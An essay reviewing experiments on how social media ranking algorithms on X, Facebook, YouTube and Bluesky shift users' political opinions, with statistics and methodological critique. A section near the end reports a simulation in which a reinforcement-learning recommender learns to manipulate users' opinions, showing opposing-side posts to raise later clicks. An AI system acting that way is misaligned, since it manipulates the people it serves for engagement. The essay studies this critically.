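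Measuring many outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will appear to show an effect by chance. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With seven independent outcomes and no real effects, the probability that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Researchers can reduce this risk by registering their plans in advance, as both the X team and the Meta teams did. They can also set a stricter threshold or, as Gauthier and colleagues did, combine all the questions on policy and current events into one index and test that.

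### What happened to X users

To measure the effect of switching the algorithm on, the researchers took 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, moved 580 of them to the algorithmic feed and left the other 626 where they were. The last column of the table shows the effect of the opposite switch among 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Moved to the algorithmic feed | Effect of switching on, in points (95% confidence interval) | Effect of switching off, in points |
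|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
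| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | −0.7 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant. The intervals for switching the algorithm on are wide, and most only just exclude zero, so the shift on the Trump investigations could be under one point or as much as ten. Each person's score for policy priorities could be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so the 4.7-point effect is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up one step, not to 4.7% of people changing sides. A person could move up one step by, for example, putting immigration, inflation or crime among their top priorities in place of something else.

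The combined index gives firmer evidence. Switching the algorithm on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.21. Switching the algorithm off moved it by only 0.02, and the reported p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12. That is well outside the range, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

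Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other). Switching the algorithm on changed a combined measure of these two outcomes by an estimated −0.004 standard deviations. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues are easier to change than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. The change in opinions seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

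The browser extension provided 268,532 posts from each feed, which the researchers classified with the language model Llama 3. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, an increase of about 20%, while liberal posts were 1.0 point more common, an increase of 3%. Posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common, a drop of more than half. Posts from entertainment accounts were 9.1 points more common, and those from political activists 5.9 points. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

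Users whom the researchers had moved to the algorithmic feed also followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.32). There was no significant increase in the number of liberal accounts they followed. The algorithm had raised the shares of posts by liberal and conservative activists by about the same number of percentage points, so greater exposure alone does not explain the difference. Something about the users or the posts made users more inclined to follow the conservative activists.

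Gauthier and colleagues examined what these people's chronological feeds contained at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5) than in the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting, a 60% increase. Going back to the chronological feed would therefore not have restored what these users saw before. People the experiment switched off the algorithm ended up following much the same kinds of accounts as people who stayed on it. The researchers conclude that after users switch the algorithm off, they keep following the activists they found through it, and that this helps explain why switching it off had no effect on opinions.

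This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no participant was switched to the algorithm and then off it again. The evidence that users' follows persist comes from people who had been on the algorithm for an unknown time, and the evidence that the algorithm leads users to follow new accounts comes from a different group, who had preferred the chronological feed. People who like to control what they see may react differently from others when they lose that control. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality. Because the algorithmic feed is X's default, many of the chronological users had probably tried it before, so the experiment may not have captured the effect of using it for the first time.

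Most of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praised the method but questioned how far the results extend. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, noted that participants already used X frequently and that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over the long term. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thought the effects came from greater engagement and amplification rather than "direct ideological persuasion".

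Quattrociocchi's contrast is only partly convincing. Ranking posts for engagement may explain why conservative posts appeared, but it doesn't explain why users changed their minds about Trump or Zelensky after seeing them. Good arguments, bad arguments or repetition may have persuaded them, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these. Belén Laspra, who teaches philosophy at the University of Oviedo, said that the study "does not demonstrate massive manipulation". That is correct, but the study does show that the feed changed people's opinions, which is a good part of what such a claim would need.

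### The Meta experiments of 2020

Most of the earlier evidence comes from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American election. Meta's staff took part in the research, but the academics had the final say over the analysis. The company did not pay them and could not block publication.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers had hypothesised that this would reduce polarisation over political issues. The users who were moved spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil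 language. But the researchers detected no significant change in polarisation or other political attitudes over the three months.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that left the algorithm running but changed what it promoted. For the same three months, Facebook moved posts lower in a user's feed if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's political leaning. The sample was 23,377 people. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what they saw, while sources from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%.

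The researchers measured eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no significant effect on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. The eighth, for how consistently people favoured their own side's candidates, was 0.056, in the opposite direction from what critics of echo chambers would expect. The researchers also looked for effects in particular groups, such as conservatives or people with poor digital skills. None of these 272 estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests, though about 14 would have been expected to look significant by chance without it.

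The change to people's feeds may have been smaller than it sounds. On a typical day, people in the control group saw 143 posts from like-minded sources and people in the treatment group saw 92. But only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw was about politics or social issues, so the treatment group may have seen only three or four fewer political posts from like-minded sources a day. They also engaged more readily with the like-minded posts that remained.

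In a third experiment, Facebook removed reshared posts for three months from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The people in this subset saw much less political news, but again their attitudes did not change detectably. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* reports that the only significant effect was that they knew less about the news.

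Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, told the school that political attitudes are "very sticky", and that people who find their feed dull may turn to cable television or other websites. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, were less sure of the reason. In UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, they suggested that the changes might not have lasted long enough, that people have other sources of information, or that the platforms had already been around too long.

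### Did Facebook change its algorithm during the study?

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the algorithmic one. Around the November election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

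This matters because Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, which made the algorithm look like a protection against misinformation. For example, if such content made up 10% of the chronological feed, it would have made up 5.9% of the algorithmic feed. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic share by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would have been 7.8% without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%.

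That calculation probably overstates the effect of the measures. The experiment began almost six weeks before the election, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Some of the measures also ended early. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure demoted posts about voter fraud that contained certain keywords, but Facebook withdrew it on 30 November. Facebook withdrew several others in early December, while the experiment was still running, and brought them back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The dates for most of the 63 measures are not public.

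The original researchers replied that their conclusions still stood. In a statement in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they stressed that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and noted that their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking might have produced different results. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal *Science* that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The critics objected in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures.

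The researchers' reply is accurate, but it narrows their result. Readers wanted to know whether Facebook's ordinary algorithm affects people's politics, and a comparison with an emergency version can't rule that out. The criticism applies less directly to the findings on attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues measured exposure to news, not beliefs. They suggest only that some of the other results might also have been different under the usual algorithm.

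Experiments without a platform's cooperation have the same weakness. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its ranking during their study without their knowledge. Even if the software stays the same, its effects can change as the world changes. In their simulations of Italian Twitter, Pisani and colleagues found that a chronological feed usually reduced engagement but increased it in about a third of the months.

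### Why switching off may not undo switching on

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares these experiments to testing the language app Duolingo by asking people who have used it for years to stop for a week. They would still speak the language at the end of the week, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. This kind of dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

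The problem becomes clearer with some notation. Let Y(past, present) be a user's attitude given the feed they used for years and the feed they have now, with A for the algorithmic feed and C for the chronological one. Critics of Facebook want to know what years of algorithmic ranking have done to people, which is Y(A, A) − Y(C, C). This difference has two parts:

Y(A, A) − Y(C, C) = [Y(A, A) − Y(A, C)] + [Y(A, C) − Y(C, C)]

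The first part is the change when long-term users switch the algorithm off, which Guess and colleagues measured over three months. The second part is whatever remains of the algorithm's past influence after they switch it off. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off can't measure the second part, because everyone in it has the same kind of history with the algorithm.

Suppose that Ruth, the YouTube viewer, has a polarisation score of 58 after years of algorithmic recommendations, and that it would have been 56 if she had used only a chronological feed. If she now switches to a chronological feed and her score is still 58 three months later, the switch has reversed none of the algorithm's 2-point effect. An experiment that switches the algorithm off would therefore miss that effect.

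This was a reasonable worry about the Meta results even before the X study. Nyhan and colleagues had raised it themselves, writing that they could not capture the effects of earlier Facebook use and that an increase in like-minded content might have more effect than a decrease. The X study found such a difference on one platform, where switching the algorithm on changed users' opinions but switching it off did not. If the researchers had tested only switching it off, they would have reported no political effect, much as the Meta teams did.

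The Meta results are now weaker evidence that years of using Facebook's algorithm had no effect, but they are not evidence that it had one. X in 2023 differed from Facebook in 2020 in its owner, its ranking and how much politics its users saw, so findings from X do not establish that Facebook's algorithm had a hidden effect. Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that their results varied with how long people had been on Facebook. This is some evidence against an influence that builds up over the years, though probably few of their participants were new to the platform.

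The X study found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction, so it also gives no reason to dismiss the null results on that outcome. The Meta experiments are still of practical use, because they show that switching existing Facebook users to a chronological feed is unlikely to calm them down within three months.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that many null results in this field may come from biases that push estimates towards zero. Besides hysteresis, they point to influence between users, which makes the two groups in an experiment more alike. In an earlier Facebook experiment, a message encouraging people to vote produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through its influence on recipients' friends. A simple comparison of people who did and didn't see the message would have missed most of the effect.

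One remedy is to assign whole clusters of friends to the same feed. To address hysteresis, researchers could also put chronological users on the algorithm for some months and then take a random half of them off it. Until researchers run such experiments, they can only guess how large any bias towards zero is. It may be large, but it could also be small, with a true effect close to zero.

### Paying people to leave

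Some researchers have compared using a platform with not using it by paying people to deactivate their accounts. Hunt Allcott and three colleagues did this with Facebook users in 2018, and according to Gauthier and colleagues it reduced political polarisation. The Meta collaboration ran a larger project of this kind around the 2020 election, in which people left either Facebook, for six weeks, or Instagram. Leaving reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

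Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow may explain why leaving the platform had political effects when switching off the algorithm did not. A person on a chronological feed still sees posts from every activist they have followed, while a person who has left sees none. This explanation fits the 2018 result well, but the 2020 result is weaker support because it may have been due to chance.

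There are simpler explanations too. Leaving a platform removes everything else on it along with the ranking, and what people do with the free time may also affect their politics. Participants know they have left, and those who agree to leave for the money offered may be the ones who care least about the platform. The experiments therefore measure only the effect of leaving on people who are willing to leave.

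Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that deactivation has the same problem as switching off an algorithm. By the autumn of 2020, voters had spent years forming an opinion of Trump, partly through Facebook, and six weeks away would hardly erase it. That is a good reason not to treat the small effect on votes as Facebook's whole influence on the election. But hysteresis is not absolute, because people in the 2018 experiment became less polarised after leaving Facebook, so at least some of their polarisation depended on continuing to use it.

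## Tracing an effect to the ranking: altered feeds, bots and simulations

When researchers moved people to X's algorithmic feed, those people saw more posts from activists, more entertainment and less news. These changes came together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. It is also hard to tell how much of any effect the software causes, because a recommender can rank only what people have posted, and it influences a user only through what she chooses to read or watch.

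Researchers noticed this problem early on in studies of online shopping. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes people who visit Amazon for winter gloves, see a hat among the recommendations and click on it. Many of them might have searched for a hat anyway, but studies that counted such clicks credited recommenders with roughly 10 to 30% of a site's activity.

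The number of videos about election fraud that Ruth watches in a month depends on three things:

videos watched = videos available × chance that the ranking shows her each one × chance that she watches one it shows

Suppose 50 videos are available, the ranking shows Ruth 40% of them, and she watches 40% of those, which is eight. If the ranking had shown her only 10%, she would have watched two. She would also have watched two if the ranking had stayed the same but she had been less interested and watched only 10% of what it showed her. So six of the eight videos depend on the ranking, and six depend on her interest. These add up to more than eight because each factor multiplies the other. It therefore makes little sense to divide responsibility for Ruth's viewing into percentages for her and the algorithm. An investigator can instead ask how her viewing changes when only the ranking changes.

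### Changing a live feed from outside

Researchers can do this on a real platform without its help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. When a volunteer opens X, the extension intercepts the posts the platform sends and forwards them to the researchers' server. A program there scores the posts, and the extension displays them in a new order. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, explains that an extension can also insert posts, rewrite them or change the displayed numbers of likes.

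The researchers see only the posts that the platform has already selected from a much larger pool. They can easily move a post down, but they may have to find posts elsewhere to show someone more of a certain kind. The method also doesn't cover phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. Martin Saveski, who helped to develop one such tool, told the science journalist Simon Makin that apps were technically more difficult but the team was exploring them.

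Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to test the effect of hostile political posts. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. These hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention.

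In the summer of 2024, the researchers randomly assigned American X users to one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the second, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds that matched the user's own politics. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days, and then the intervention ran for a week. Participants rated their feelings in surveys before and after, and in short questions that occasionally appeared in the feed. The ratings in the table are on scales from 0 to 100, and the effects are differences from the control group.

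| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the study | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved or added per person per day | 85.4 (median 22) | 10.9 (median 5.4) |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, final survey (95% interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, questions in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
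| Anger, questions in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, questions in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

About three quarters of participants did not notice the extension affecting their experience of X, so not many could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the final survey, so they were probably brief.

Moving hostile posts down the feed made existing users warmer towards the other party within a week, so some of their coldness must have depended on the posts they were still seeing. The Meta experiments had not detected such an effect, perhaps because a chronological feed removes some hostile posts and introduces others, while the extension removed nine out of ten.

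The cut in hostile posts was about four times as large as the increase, yet the two had effects of similar size. Adding hostile posts may have a stronger effect than removing the same amount, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that. If the effect were proportional to exposure, the added posts should have lowered warmth by about half a degree, which is within the interval for that experiment.

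The results only partly implicate X's own ranking. They show that X's feed left people colder than the same feed with the hostile posts moved down, but not that X had promoted those posts, which may have been in the feed because many people write them. Piccardi and colleagues think that ranking for engagement probably does amplify them, since political posts drew more engagement than other posts. But they also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, which suggests that the ranking promotes political posts in general, including hostile ones.

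### Longer trials and purpose-built feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. One promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same but also demoted insults and moral outrage. Two more replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts that a language model predicted supporters of both parties would value. The last added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

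Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier X experiment, but that experiment, by Piccardi and colleagues, measured only warmth towards the other party. Part of the 1.5 degrees in the longer trial came from people growing cooler towards their own party.

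Only two of the five alternatives individually had a statistically significant effect on polarisation: the one that also demoted outrage and the one that added news. The news result is not strictly an effect of ranking, because the extension inserted posts that the platform had not selected, which made up as much as 15% of the feed. A daily newsletter might have had the same effect. The people who got the extra news scored no better than the control group on questions about the news, so better knowledge of events was probably not what made them less hostile.

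Many people also left the trial. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, the researchers analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. They received only 3,739 responses to the last survey. They found no sign that the kinds of people who left differed between the groups, which makes a serious bias less likely, but even a small bias could explain an effect this small.

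Neither experiment could show how creators would respond if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect that politicians, journalists and other creators would post more constructively, which would reduce polarisation further. That is plausible, although some creators would presumably learn to express hostility in ways the software doesn't detect.

Researchers can avoid some of the limits of extensions by building the whole feed, which Bluesky allows. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment in which William Brady and colleagues did this. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to a chronological feed, a feed ranked for engagement like those of X and Meta, or a feed that limited toxic posts and very frequent posters. Before the 2024 election, moral outrage and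 political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one, and after the election they were nearly 80% more common. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently.

Before the experiment began, a referee pointed out that people who see more hostile posts will sensibly say that such posts are common (Nature's *Peer Review File*, 2026), which is a fair objection to treating their answers as distorted. Another question was a better test of distortion. It asked how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, so the researchers could compare the answers with what other people actually thought. Users of the engagement feed underestimated other people's disapproval. The ranking had therefore made one of their beliefs less accurate, even though their recorded behaviour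 had not changed.

Experimenters can also build their own site. Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the recommendations on a site resembling YouTube and found that short-term exposure to "filter-bubble" recommendations had limited effects on polarisation. The result counts against the idea that a brief run of one-sided recommendations is enough to polarise most viewers, but short exposure can't reveal an effect that takes months to develop. Stray and colleagues class this experiment with others on simulated platforms, whose results may not hold where people normally watch videos. In another artificial setting, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* (2026), Jason Burton and colleagues found that simple changes to the ranking affected the beliefs people formed, and that alternatives to engagement ranking could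 make those beliefs more accurate.

### Bots that copy a real viewer

An altered feed tests a ranking that researchers have designed. To study YouTube's own ranking, researchers first used either bots that followed recommendations and recorded where they led, or long records of what real people had watched. The bot studies found politically slanted recommendations but had no real viewers to compare the bots with. The viewing records did not include the recommendations that people had ignored.

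Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many from people who watched far-right videos. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. The first bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The second always took the top recommendation in the sidebar. The third picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the fourth from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers scored every video for partisanship and calculated

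preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the bot's videos

A negative number would have meant that the recommendations led to more partisan videos than the person's own choices did. The number was close to zero for viewers with centrist histories. It was clearly positive for heavy viewers of far-right videos, so the bots that followed the recommendations ended up with more moderate videos than the person had watched. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 raised the number for the sidebar's top recommendation by about 0.003, so twenty extra videos would raise it by 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation in the videos' scores.

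In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to the videos of a centrist viewer. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

These results describe YouTube in early 2023. The company had changed its recommendations in 2019 and claimed that this cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. Nobody can now run the same test on the earlier version. The bots also got through several months of viewing in two or three days.

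Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that popular accounts of the manipulative impact of algorithms are overstated. Their results are good evidence against one such account, that someone who just keeps accepting YouTube's suggestions ends up watching increasingly extreme videos. They are much weaker evidence about a viewer like Ruth, because "preference" in the formula is not what she would have watched without a recommender.

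The real people in the study made their choices with YouTube's recommendations in front of them. Suppose one in every 30 videos in Ruth's sidebar is about election fraud, and she always picks that one. A bot that picks at random will rarely choose it. The bot's viewing will look far more moderate than hers, and the formula will count the difference as her preference, even though YouTube recommended every one of those videos to her.

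The formula also counts the recommender's past influence as preference. If recommendations gave Ruth her taste for these videos years ago, she may now look for them herself and watch more of them than YouTube suggests. A bot can copy her viewing history but can't acquire that taste. Researchers can use bots to find out what YouTube serves to an account with a given history, but they need to study people to learn what those people come to believe.

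### Angry replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the choices of real users instead. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship. Participants completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values and installed an extension that recorded their For You and Following feeds. The researchers then compared the values expressed in the posts with the participants' own.

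Posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values, but the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them, according to passages quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The researchers think this happens because people reply to posts that annoy them, while they mostly like and repost things that suit them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from other responses. This is consistent with X's 2023 code, which weighted predicted replies heavily. So when a Democrat replies to a Republican politician to say that he is wrong, the software may show her more posts like his, and she may reply to those too.

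Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the finding by describing people as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The clash with users' values appeared mainly in replies, which were rare.

Members of the team report in Fast Company Middle East that X was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others or protecting nature. An earlier paper, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), found that engagement-ranked feeds prioritise individualistic values. The two findings may be compatible. The earlier figures describe which values were strongest in the ranked feed, and a value can be strong there because many people post about it. Researchers need a comparison, such as the Following feed, to find out what the ranking adds.

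Even that comparison doesn't prove the proposed loop, because nobody randomly assigned people to reply more or less. People whose feeds already contain many posts that clash with their values have more to reply to, so the posts could cause the replies without the replies bringing more such posts. The loop seemed stronger among Democrats, and Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that this might be because they respond more to posts they dislike, or because X has more right-wing content. In the second case, part of what looks like an effect of the ranking would come from what people post. A direct test would be to hide the reply button from a random half of users for a few weeks and see whether they got fewer clashing posts than the other half.

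X may already have run something close to this test. Responding to the study, its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the model for predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding. He wrote that X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the fall strongly supports the researchers' explanation, and the loop they observed in 2024 is now much weaker. But Bier gave no details of how X measured the fall.

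If the loop existed, it changed what people saw and perhaps how often they argued. The study compared users' values with their feeds but did not test whether the feeds changed anyone's values or beliefs. Whether people wanted to see the posts they replied to is a separate question.

### Recommenders trained on simulated users

In a simulation, researchers decide how creators and users behave, so they can see exactly what the recommender does. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses simulation to study recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a series of actions. Such a recommender can get more clicks later by changing a user's opinions now, as in the case that worried Farquhar and colleagues. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition,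 a recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. They also assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side raises users' chance of clicking on posts from their own side, to at most 75%.

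Tampering can increase the number of clicks a recommender gets. Showing this user 30 left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose each right-wing post raises the chance of a click on later left-wing posts by five percentage points (an invented figure). Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would then get 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks.

The trained recommender found a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political side and most of the second quarter showing posts from the opposing side. In the second half, it mainly showed posts from the user's own side. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including simulated users that were not used in training. It showed centrist users, whose opinions it could not usefully change, what they already liked. A much simpler program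 earned similar rewards by making random recommendations for ten rounds and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary, but the recommender learned it again each time the researchers retrained it.

This shows that software can learn to change its users without being programmed to. Whether real recommenders have the same incentive depends on how real people respond. In the arithmetic above, tampering reduces total clicks if each opposing post adds less than about one percentage point, because the recommender loses more clicks on right-wing posts than it later gains. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their assumption on research suggesting that posts from the other side can polarise people, and they acknowledge that they simplified it greatly. But experiments that increased exposure to the other party's content have found both rises and falls in polarisation,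 as Piccardi and colleagues point out. In the 2020 Facebook experiment that demoted like-minded sources, people saw more from the other side and did not become detectably more polarised.

A system might also fail to act on a real incentive. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons, such as too little data, too little training, or settling on a fairly good strategy and never finding the best. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a basic learning method that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually, but the more complex methods that large platforms would need lack that guarantee.

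Their definition also covers influence that few people would call manipulation. For example, a recommender is tampering with a beginner if it shows them an introduction to chess because people who learn the rules go on to enjoy chess videos. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their simulation can't distinguish a user who has learned something from one whose loyalties have become more fixed.

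To test whether such an incentive affects people, a platform could randomly assign users to a recommender trained on long-term engagement or to one trained only to get the next click. After several months, it could give both groups the same feed and survey their opinions. If the first group's clicks and answers were both more one-sided than the second group's, training for long-term engagement would have changed those users.

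## Testing whether users endorse what the recommender led them to

A recommender can change people in ways they welcome. Suppose Nadia finished two videos about fasting in March and eight in June, and an experiment has shown that her feed gave her the taste for them. She may be pleased about this or wish it had never happened. If autonomy depends on what a person endorses on reflection, her attitude helps determine whether the feed manipulated her.

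Before the feed influences Nadia, an investigator can ask her how she would like to change. Afterwards, the investigator can ask whether she approves of the change, and ask again once she knows how it came about. Her actions, such as paying for a tool that limits her viewing, are also evidence. The answers may conflict. Also, much of the available evidence concerns social media as a whole rather than the ranking, and someone who wants to spend less time on Instagram may have no complaint about how it orders posts.

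### Asking beforehand

Ashton and Franklin objected that the idea of "natural" preference shifts leaves out whether users welcome them. They want recommenders to take account of meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise but wish they liked it.

People may want to keep their guilty pleasures. Nadia might be slightly ashamed of enjoying celebrity gossip but have no intention of giving it up. So the investigator should also ask which tastes she would like to gain or lose. Ashton and Franklin add that people care how their preferences change. Nadia might be happy to become interested in fasting by reading about it, but not by having an app fill her evenings with it.

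They suggest that a recommender could ask permission before showing something likely to change a user, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The platform would have to predict the change, which is difficult. A researcher only needs to record in March what Nadia wants, then compare that with what has happened by June.

The comparison makes sense only if Nadia's wishes are fairly stable. Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences usually are. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish too. A more common problem is that Nadia may never have thought about fasting and may form a view only because someone asks. The investigator should let her answer that she has no view, and perhaps ask twice before the experiment begins to see whether her answer changes.

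### Asking afterwards

Brown uses "volitional alignment" to mean acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. In his example, a lawyer goes to work every day but lacks volitional alignment, because she chose her career to please her parents and wants to be a painter. He argues that current recommenders produce misalignment by design, because they learn from clicks and viewing time, which are a poor guide to the desires people endorse.

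Brown is right about the signals, but his conclusion is too strong. A recommender that can't distinguish guilty pleasures from innocent ones will recommend both, and the amount of misalignment depends on how many of each people click on. Measuring it requires asking users which of their clicks were guilty pleasures.

Smitha Milli and five colleagues tested this for Twitter's ranking in their 2025 journal article *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used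 Twitter.

Twitter users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, by 0.37. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform, so greater use evidently did not mean that people wanted the political tweets it selected.

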